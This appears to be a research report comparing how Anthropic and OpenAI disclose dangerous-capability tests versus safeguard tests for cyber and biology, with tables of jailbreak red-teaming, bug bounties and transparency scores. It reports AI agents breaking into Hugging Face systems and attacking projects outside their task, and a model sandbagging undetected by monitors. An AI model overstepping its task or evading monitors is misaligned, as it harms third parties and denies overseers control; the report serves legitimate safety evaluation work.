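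Anthropic reports how often and how quickly Fable 5's safeguards reacted for only one test, ExploitBench. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3 per cent), after an average of 27 turns. The model had up to 300 turns, so the flag usually came early. But an attacker would have had the stronger model until then, and Anthropic does not report how many of the 16 steps the model had completed by that point. Anthropic did not run Fable 5 directly, which would have settled this, so "nearly identical to Opus 4.8" is a plausible inference rather than a measured result.

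The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested early versions of Mythos 5. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview. It did not complete attacks on a similar network with basic defences or on a simulated industrial control system. AISI judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once it had gained access. AISI warned that real networks might be harder to attack because nobody was defending the simulated ones.

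### Attacks on the cyber safeguards

None of these benchmarks involved an attacker who tried to hide what they were doing. To test this, Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or creating ransomware, and asked people and programs to get a protected model to complete them. It chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so if an attack failed, it was probably because of a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability.

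Anthropic also stated in advance that it expected the defences to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect.

| Attackers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to several steps of some longer attacks |
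| Public bug bounty on Gray Swan's platform | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five on another technique | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
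| 10a Labs | The cyber classifiers | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with harmful single requests |

The British institute's result is the most important because its testers attacked the launch version and invented their own methods. They needed only hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so for those questions the safeguards fell well short of "several days". The unnamed partner's score of zero doesn't contradict this, since it used jailbreaks that were already public. After two more days, the institute couldn't get the model to carry out a complete attack reliably, though it was still trying when Anthropic released Fable 5. It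 warned against using the hours it took as a measure of robustness, because it had needed to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are "extremely difficult" to break is therefore reasonable for long, automated attacks but too strong for single answers. Long attacks probably matter more, because a person who must assemble an attack from separate answers gains less than one who can delegate it to the model. Press coverage did not make this distinction. SecurityWeek reported at the launch that independent red-teaming had failed to uncover critical bypasses, which makes the safeguards sound stronger than the card does.

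The bug bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, the average attempt lasted about 36 seconds. Anthropic also listed three limitations. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as real attackers could. The public contest also used Opus 4.8, with a probe built for that model, rather than Fable 5.

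Its automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, could divide a task into innocent-looking pieces and start again whenever the target blocked it. With each target's usual safeguards in place, the attacker completed 73 per cent of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent against Fable 5. This comparison is much fairer than a block rate alone, but the ideal baseline would be the same attacker against Mythos 5, with only the safeguards changed.

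The 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 matters as much as the 5 per cent. Opus 4.8 was also on sale to the public, and Anthropic recommends it, with vetting, for security work that Fable 5 blocks. An attacker who fails with Fable 5 can try the same task on Opus 4.8 and will often succeed. Fable 5's safeguards keep attackers from using its additional abilities, but they do not reduce what attackers could already get from Anthropic. Anthropic's threat intelligence report covering December 2025 to August 2026 describes attackers who used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5 had been available for less than three months of that period, so the cases provide little evidence yet of how well its safeguards work.

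### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic said in the June card that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it would improve precision later. In a separate post on the safeguards, Anthropic explained that the classifiers also block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that are similar to the harmful ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false positives as a result.

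Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as saying that the safeguards activate in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure includes correct interruptions as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also a share of all sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with security or biology. If 5 in every 100 sessions concerned those subjects and the classifiers interrupted 4 of them, the overall figure would be only 4 per cent, but security researchers and biologists would lose the stronger model in four out of five of their sessions.

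Anthropic tested Fable 5 with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages, and the card reports that it refused 0.01 per cent of them through the API and 0.49 per cent in the Claude app. These low rates are easy to misread because the test covered 16 policy areas, including child safety and elections, not just security and biology, and Anthropic ran it with the switch to Opus 4.8 active. If a classifier wrongly flagged a question and Opus 4.8 then answered it, the test would probably count no refusal, even though the user had received a weaker answer. The cyber chapter gives no figure for how much legitimate security work the classifiers block.

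Anthropic later narrowed its blocking. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new models equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic kept most of Fable 5's restrictions on risky dual-use work but allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Claude Opus 5 already could. This should spare many defenders from being blocked by mistake. Because the change widened what is permitted, a lower blocking rate afterwards would not by itself show that the classifiers had become more accurate.

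### Biology: a new threshold and few numbers on the classifiers

The June card has about 16 pages of chemical and biological capability tests. It also has a section on attacks against the cyber safeguards but none on attacks against the biological safeguards, even though Fable 5 has new biology classifiers that restrict its use for frontier research.

Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5's capabilities made those classifiers more important. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. For new weapons, it judged the model to be below the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, and that the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

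As Google had done before its finding on Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic had recently changed the definition. Two weeks before the release, it revised its threshold for new weapons to follow the threat more closely. A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. In February, Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be below the level of concern, explaining that the model could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors. By June, it believed that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could give them significant uplift. That was not enough to reach the revised threshold. The new definition may describe the danger better, but a model judged below the threshold in June could be more capable than that judgment had suggested in February.

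Anthropic judged that the new classifiers "significantly reduce" the risk compared with releasing Fable 5 without them. But it also thought that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. In 2025, Anthropic had simply excluded such states from the attackers it claimed to stop. It gave no test result in either case, but the new statement makes clear what the exclusion means in practice.

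Anthropic has also given reasons for reporting less about capabilities. In the June card, it said it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if it has already applied the safeguards the threshold requires, since the answer then matters less to the overall risk. In February, it said it reserves its expensive uplift trials for weaker models whose need for stronger safeguards is uncertain. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but the strongest models may get less of the evidence that best shows how much a person gains from using them, even though limiting their risk then depends on the safeguards.

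### The yardstick applied to cyber and biology

The cyber ratings come from the June card, and the ratings for the biological classifiers come from the February risk report, which replaced the 2025 safeguards report.

| Question | Cyber ability | Cyber safeguards | Biological classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Fully: Mythos 5 with safeguards off | Partly: Fable 5 in some tests, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards in others | Not at all: classifiers that changed repeatedly |
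| Method | Fully: tasks, tools and grading | Fully: types of task, tools and limits on the attackers | Partly: terms of the bounty, searches for jailbreaks |
| Trials | Fully: for example, 250 attempts on Firefox | Partly: attempts or hours for most tests, but no number of tasks for the automated attacker | Partly: over 100 testers a month, no number of attempts |
| Baseline | Fully: earlier models | Partly: other models with weaker safeguards | Not at all |
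| Result and uncertainty | Partly: exact scores, no margins of error | Partly: exact counts, no margins of error or false-positive rate | Partly: no public universal jailbreak known, no number of private ones |
| Pass mark | Partly: two tiers, described in words | Partly: "several days" against top experts | Partly: the 2025 forecast of one day in five to ten |
| What would change the conclusion | Not at all | Partly: a public universal jailbreak would prompt an update | Partly: seven kinds of change to watch for, without numbers |
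| Outside check | Fully: UK AISI, with its findings | Fully: UK AISI and three named firms, with their findings | Partly: outside testers, without their findings |

In cybersecurity, Anthropic answered nearly as many of the questions about its safeguards as about the model's abilities. The remaining gap mainly concerns the baseline and the different versions that were attacked. For biology, Anthropic moved its account of the safeguards to another document, which omits most of the measurements. The February report adds a record of what happened after release, which the 2025 report could not have included, but it contains no new test of the updated classifiers. Anthropic had good material for such a test, since it says it ran a bug bounty before each significant change.

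## GPT-6 Astra: safeguards for a model at OpenAI's highest cyber risk level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the one level above High in its framework. The Critical rating applies only to cyber attack. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rated Astra High, the same rating it gave GPT-5 a year earlier.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company would not yet name a general release date. Two days later it released the model with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a short *Safety overview* (2026). The overview repeats the card's seven-point opening summary and contains hardly any figures,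 so most of the evidence is in the card.

### The tests behind the rating

A model is Critical in cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI does not say which condition Astra met, but its plain-language account of the finding matches the first.

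The company compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. The security firm Irregular ran the last two tests in this table.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines (183 cases) | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
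| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI lists this score among the model's achievements in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, but warns in the card that the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

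OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's success rate on this version was 31.5 per cent, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because ExploitBench combines five attempts and gives partial credit, but the lower score is a better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar flaws.

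The evidence closest to the definition of Critical comes from OpenAI's own experts, who had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build they had used lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI had described the browser result in *Path to Astra* without mentioning the weaker build.

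Irregular's results are less alarming. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. These results don't contradict those of OpenAI's experts, who used other targets. But the definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two. OpenAI also gives no score that would make a model Critical, so the rating is a judgement, which OpenAI appears to have made cautiously.

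### What ordinary users can get from Astra

OpenAI says its safeguards have to prevent attackers from misusing Astra and prevent Astra from doing harm through actions nobody authorised. It names three misuse scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions.

Most of the claims that follow in the card are about how the safeguards are designed. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse prohibited cyber requests, and to refuse more of them from accounts it considers risky. In higher-risk uses, classifiers read the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second check determines whether the answer is harmful. The two-tier monitoring that OpenAI used for biology in 2025 also covers cybersecurity. It is meant to stop people without special permission from using Astra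 for large-scale vulnerability research or for chaining exploits together. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying.

OpenAI says it first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, then extended access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Limiting access is a sensible precaution, but its effectiveness depends on the vetting. OpenAI does not say how many organisations it approved or how many applicants it rejected, whereas Anthropic at least published how many people could bypass its biological classifiers.

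The clearest measurement of the cyber restrictions is in a passage about helping defenders. OpenAI gave Astra the same kinds of task with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue:

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Cyber red-teaming | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

This comparison uses one model and changes only the restrictions, which is what was missing for Claude Fable 5. The restrictions remove nearly all of Astra's usefulness for these tasks, including for honest defenders, who write such exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. The test is limited because OpenAI designed it to measure usefulness and does not describe any attempt to disguise the requests.

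### Results under attack

*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber jailbreak attempts (disguised requests), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI used attacker models to write a fixed set of prompts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Astra is 88.4 to 94.4. The attackers had practised on earlier GPT models, which makes the earlier models look worse. Half the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, so the test measures more than memory of familiar attacks.

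The figure is for the model without its classifiers, and is the lowest of Astra's five scores on this test. For biology and violence, Astra refused between 94.7 and 98.3 per cent.

On cyber requests drawn from real chats, Astra's average safety score was 0.970 out of 1, compared with 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored lower on one set of agent tasks (0.992 against 0.998) but higher on another (0.997 against 0.985). Astra was no safer than Sol with ordinary cyber requests, so the improvement seems to be in resisting deliberate attacks.

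OpenAI also tested the combined safeguards by replaying cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing on ExploitBench. None produced a result that counted as an exploit, whereas Astra scores 100 per cent on the same benchmark with Daybreak Blue access.

New attacks were more successful. OpenAI's automated searches found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company introduced fixes and says it is still testing them. It does not say how many jailbreaks it found or how much of its ability Astra kept while jailbroken, which OpenAI could have measured on ExploitBench. It says part of the automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, but a reader can't convert that into the time a human attacker would need.

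Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which include how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model. OpenAI does not name the organisations or say how many hours they spent.

OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-5's outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute contributed to both cards, but its published tests of Astra concern the model's conduct and how easily others can monitor it. There is less outside evidence on cyber misuse of Astra, which OpenAI treats as Critical for cyber risk, than there was on biological misuse of GPT-5, which it treated as High for biological risk.

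The card fills one gap from 2025 by reporting how well the two monitoring tiers perform together. OpenAI adds that its reasoning monitor performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5, an older and weaker model. OpenAI says it put most of the new work into the model's refusals and into monitoring across several conversations.

### Harm without a malicious user

The second danger had already occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gave models an incentive to attack the surrounding infrastructure when their assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

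The UK AI Security Institute's own simulations were less reassuring. Astra attacked open-source projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out such access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behaviour.

A new monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI says the monitor may miss harmful behaviour or react too late, and that coverage varies between products. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests without getting caught, the company's monitors missed most cases, and it concluded that it probably could not detect such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can underperform undetected, but not that it is inclined to. The result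 still weakens any finding that Astra lacks a dangerous skill, including the finding that it is below Critical in biology.

### Security of the weights

OpenAI describes its security controls in two short paragraphs. The first repeats the 2025 list almost unchanged, and the second adds stricter isolation of riskier research. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it encrypts stored copies of Astra. All of these claims describe how the controls are designed. OpenAI again names no class of attacker and reports no audit or simulated theft.

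Protecting the weights from theft matters more for Astra than it did for GPT-5, because OpenAI now also relies on vetting users, which would not apply to a thief. OpenAI's list of cyber threats covers jailbreaks, harmful work split into harmless-looking parts, and hijacked accounts of trusted users, but not theft of the weights.

### Biology has less text and a better outside test

By a rough count, the safeguards chapter has 950 words specific to cyber security and 770 specific to biology. The descriptions of the monitors, account enforcement and most red-teaming apply to both.

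The biological part has the more useful outside test, one that measures both failures to refuse and refusals of harmless requests. SecureBio found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. The cyber part has no comparable outside result. SecureBio has cautioned that the answers its test counts as failures vary a good deal in how dangerous they are.

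In OpenAI's own test, the model alone responded safely to 99.8 per cent of severe biological requests and 97.0 per cent of dual-use ones. The complete system did worse than this in SecureBio's test, most likely because the two organisations used different requests and different rules for what counts as safe.

Capability thresholds are also clearer for biology. OpenAI now gives an indicative threshold for every biology test, which it did not do for GPT-5. Astra passed three of the four High thresholds and none of the four Critical ones. One of the three passes depended on counting refusals as correct answers, which raised the score from 63 to 90 per cent against a threshold of 80. The Critical thresholds are preliminary and are based partly on a survey of 14 experts.

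### From "Critical" to "sufficient"

OpenAI said its safeguards were sufficient before it published most of this evidence. *Path to Astra* said that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", but described a new wave of red-teaming as still in progress. According to the card, OpenAI's leadership drew on an internal Safeguards Report, again published only in summary, when it decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

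A reader can follow part of OpenAI's argument. Astra can attack well-defended software, but with ordinary access it rarely completes such work, and the older jailbreaks OpenAI replayed did not restore the ability. The rest of the argument depends on OpenAI's judgement, because the card contains neither the efficacy thresholds nor the assessment of remaining risk that the framework requires. OpenAI names three catastrophic scenarios but doesn't say how likely each one is with the safeguards in place.

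Some supporting claims also lack published evidence. OpenAI says, based on "retrospective testing", that its earlier production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but *Path to Astra* contains no results from that testing. The card has no figures on how quickly OpenAI detects and bans abusive accounts, or how often banned users return.

The eight questions give these ratings for the September documents:

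| Question | Cyber ability | Cyber safeguards | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Partly: Daybreak Blue access for ExploitBench, less clear for other tests | Fully: model alone for refusals, protected system for red-teaming | Fully: model alone in OpenAI's tests, protected system in SecureBio's |
| Method | Fully: tasks, tools and rules for success | Partly: types of test, with few details of the attacks | Partly: types of test, with few details of the requests |
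| Trials | Fully: for example, 41 flaws and five attempts at each | Partly: computing time, but no hours for outside testers | Partly: computing time shared with the cyber tests |
| Baseline | Fully: GPT-5.6 Sol | Fully: GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra with Daybreak Blue | Fully: GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Result and uncertainty | Partly: exact scores, few margins of error | Partly: margins for refusals, no number of new jailbreaks | Partly: both kinds of error, few margins |
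| Pass mark | Partly: a definition in words | Not at all | Not at all |
| What would change the conclusion | Not at all | Not at all | Partly: assumes attackers need repeated help, without a trigger |
| Outside check | Fully: Irregular, with its scores | Partly: four unnamed organisations, with a one-sentence finding | Fully: SecureBio, with its scores |

### Changes after release

By 20 October, OpenAI had listed six changes to the card, the latest from 29 September. None of them revised the main chapter on Astra's safeguards. OpenAI corrected some health scores, explained the limits of its alignment tests more fully, and added appendices on two cheaper models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The *Safety overview* does not include the added caution about alignment.

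The dots appendix nevertheless gives new figures on the safeguards. OpenAI ran the same cyber requests through dots and its coding product, Codex, to check that the safeguards worked equally well in both. They blocked 92 per cent of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in each product. They blocked 87.5 per cent of requests for what OpenAI calls high-risk cyber activity in dots, and 85 per cent in Codex. OpenAI does not say why the rate was lower for the riskier requests, or whether the model itself refused some of those that the safeguards missed. The two high-risk percentages would fit a test of only 40 requests, in which case the products differed by one request.

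## How the cases compare and what outside scorers found

In all five cases, the companies answered the eight questions more completely for dangerous capabilities than for safeguards against misuse. In the table, "6 / 2 / 0" means six full answers, two partial answers and no unanswered questions.

| Company and release | Risk domain | Capability findings | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
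| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Biology | 6 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 1 |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (July and August 2025) | Biology | 6 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro (August and November 2025) | CBRN | 2 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 5, one rating for both domains |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber | 4 / 4 / 0 | As above |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Cyber | 5 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 6 / 0 |
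| Anthropic: risk report (February 2026) | Biology | Not rated | 0 / 6 / 2 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Cyber | 4 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 4 / 2 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Biology | Not rated | 3 / 4 / 1 |

Together, the companies fully answered 27 of 48 questions about capabilities (56 per cent) and 9 of 56 about safeguards (16 per cent). Most of their safeguard answers were partial, such as a block rate without the number of test items. They left only 11 safeguard questions blank, and Google accounts for 5 of those. The Google ratings stop at November 2025, so they exclude Gemini 4 Argon's report, which has a chapter of safeguard tests and would probably score higher.

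If a partial answer earns half a point, Opus 4 scored 7 out of 8 for capabilities and 4 for safeguards, a gap of 3 points. The gap was 2 points for OpenAI's 2025 releases, and 3.5 (CBRN) or 4.5 (cyber) for Google's. In the 2026 cyber cases, the gap fell to 1 point for Anthropic and 1.5 for OpenAI. These smaller gaps aren't clear evidence of progress, because the risk domain changed along with the year. For biological safeguards alone, OpenAI's score rose from 4.5 to 5 and Anthropic's fell from 4 to 3. These ratings involve judgement, so a half-point difference means little.

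### The answers that are missing

The companies' reporting on safeguards is weakest on the pass mark, which is how well the safeguards had to work before release. No company stated it fully, and four of the seven safeguard ratings recorded no answer at all. The companies also never fully reported the number of trials, the result with its uncertainty, or what would change the conclusion.

The companies reported capability tests much more fully than safeguard tests. They always gave a baseline, and in five of the six capability ratings they fully identified the version, the method and the number of trials. The three blanks in the capability ratings are for the GPT-5, Mythos 5 and Astra cards, which give the model's score and compare it with earlier models but omit what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

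Reporting on safeguards was better than reporting on capabilities in three places. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 said more about what would change their view of the safeguards than their view of the model's capabilities, and OpenAI identified the tested version of Astra more clearly for its cyber safeguards than for its cyber capabilities. Outside checking was rated the same for safeguards as for capabilities in four of the five cases, and the exception was Astra's cyber safeguards.

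Whether the companies cover design better than effectiveness depends on the safeguard. On protecting model weights from theft, they published almost nothing except design claims. Anthropic's account for Opus 4 rates 0 / 5 / 3, and OpenAI's account for its 2025 releases rates 0 / 0 / 8. For misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI described their classifiers and published test results, many of them incomplete. In 2025, Google published only a partial description and no measurements.

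### Thirteen companies on a common scale

These ratings cover three companies and use a yardstick made for this comparison, so outside scores are a useful check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, with no partial credit. Two people scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4 per cent of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

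The index covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The scores for the three companies work out as follows:

| What the company disclosed | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | OpenAI (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of general capabilities, at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | No | No | No |
| Tests of risks, at release | Yes | No | Yes |
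| A list of mitigations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which mitigation addresses which risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| How well the mitigations work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measures against theft of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code and prompts for repeating the mitigation tests | No | No | No |
| **Score for capabilities** (4 indicators) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Score for risks** (5 indicators) | 60% | 20% | 60% |
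| **Score for mitigations** (5 indicators) | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The index mostly measures whether a company disclosed something, not how much a reader could conclude from it. All three companies can therefore score highest on mitigations without contradicting the answers to the eight questions. Anthropic and OpenAI each get the point for effectiveness, regardless of how many test items they used or whether they set a pass mark. The capability score is low because it includes two demanding indicators on which all three companies fail: publishing the code and prompts behind the tests, and measuring how far the test questions overlap with the training data.

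The "capabilities" in the index are also general ones, such as coding. The index counts tests for dangerous abilities under "risks", along with tests for problems such as bias. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published general capability tests at release, but only four published risk tests and only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence on how well their mitigations work. Most of the drop is therefore between general capability tests and risk tests, rather than between risk tests and evidence on mitigations.

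The index supports the view that companies report more on how safeguards are designed than on how well they work. Eight companies listed their mitigations, five matched them to risks, and three reported their effectiveness. Google listed mitigations without evidence that they work, which fits its low rating on the eight questions.

OpenAI's point for theft protection is harder to explain from its cards, which describe security in a few general sentences. One reason may be that companies supplied information to the index in different ways. OpenAI and Google submitted reports, and some companies disclosed security measures in theirs for the first time. Anthropic did not submit a report, so the index team compiled one from public sources, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic's score is therefore closer to what a reader could have learned from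 its published documents.

OpenAI's total fell by 14 points from the previous year, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. These falls partly reflect changes in the scoring, because the team replaced or revised most of the indicators and made several stricter. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still describes the 2025 decline and reports no newer trend.

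### Counting pages

The Future of Life Institute has compared the cards in another way, by length. Its inventory from the summer of 2025 gives these page counts:

| Section | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | o3 and o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole card | 122 | 31.5 | 17 |
| Ordinary safety tests | 10.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Tests for severe risks | 36 | 16 | 8 |
| External evaluations | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
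| Alignment assessment | 29 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Separate safeguards report | 25 | Not listed | Not listed |

By this count, Anthropic wrote about three pages on severe risks for every two on safeguards. The difference in evidence is larger than the difference in page counts, because the pages on severe risks are largely test results, while much of the safeguards report covers design and interpretation rather than how often the safeguards fail.

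Longer sections aren't necessarily more informative either. According to the Future of Life Institute, the biology tests take up 5 pages in the GPT-5 card and 16 in the Opus 4 card. Yet OpenAI's biology reporting in 2025 fully answers six of the eight questions, as many as Anthropic's uplift trial does. Layout, charts and the number of models in a card all affect its length. For safeguards, OpenAI's small table comparing Astra under ordinary and special access is more useful for judging the restrictions than several pages on how the monitors work.

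The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) updates the institute's assessment with evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Mythos 5, Astra or Argon. It lists where each card's capability tests are instead of giving totals by section. The biology and chemistry tests take up 11 pages for Opus 4.7 and 8 for GPT-5.5. The institute found one relevant page in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card and took the rest from the older report on Gemini 3 Pro.

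A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, with OpenAI slightly ahead because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers. This grade combines six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities;
- elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do;
- human uplift trials;
- independent review of the company's evaluations;
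- outside testing before release;
- bug bounties.

The first three are about measuring capabilities, and only bug bounties are mainly about finding weaknesses in a finished system. Elsewhere, the index includes safety benchmarks and a grade for how each company's framework treats risk, but none of its 37 indicators specifically covers how often deployed classifiers or account checks stop misuse. So the C+ doesn't show that a company reports well on its safeguards. The index also shows that an independent scorer can prioritize capability tests as much as the companies do.

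### How strong is the capability reporting?

The main objection to the comparison is that capability reporting is a poor standard for judging safeguard reporting. If companies also describe their capability tests badly, the table may exaggerate the gap between the two by giving companies credit for numbers that are weak evidence.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence for this. In October 2025, the researchers compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They chose these reports because the three were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts rated each criterion separately and settled disagreements with the third author, and the companies' safety teams could comment on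 the result.

At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single test met that many. Each model's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or specific conditions that would prove the company's conclusion wrong.

Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and that comparison showed steady improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the test.

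OpenAI's o3 report shows how a test's format can hide a model's progress in virology. On a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. The test's developer, SecureBio, later used its recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

Reed and colleagues also criticised Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions test factual recall or the ability to plan. Anthropic could have published one question with the dangerous details removed.

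Stein-Perlman makes a different complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argues that even where the results are clear, the companies don't explain why they indicate safety. He cites o3's strong biology results and OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI said its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level challenges, but its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them, and the company never said what score would be too high. Stein-Perlman considers Google's cyber results low enough to suggest that the model was safe, but Google didn't state its thresholds either.

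He also called two of Anthropic's published thresholds for biology "absurd", including the one for the uplift trial on acquiring a biological weapon. His criticism holds for the upper mark, a fivefold uplift, which would have required a score of 125 per cent because the internet-only group averaged 25 per cent. The lower mark of 2.8 times, or 70 per cent, was achievable. Under the eight questions, Anthropic gets full credit for this pass mark because it published the numbers, whether or not they make sense.

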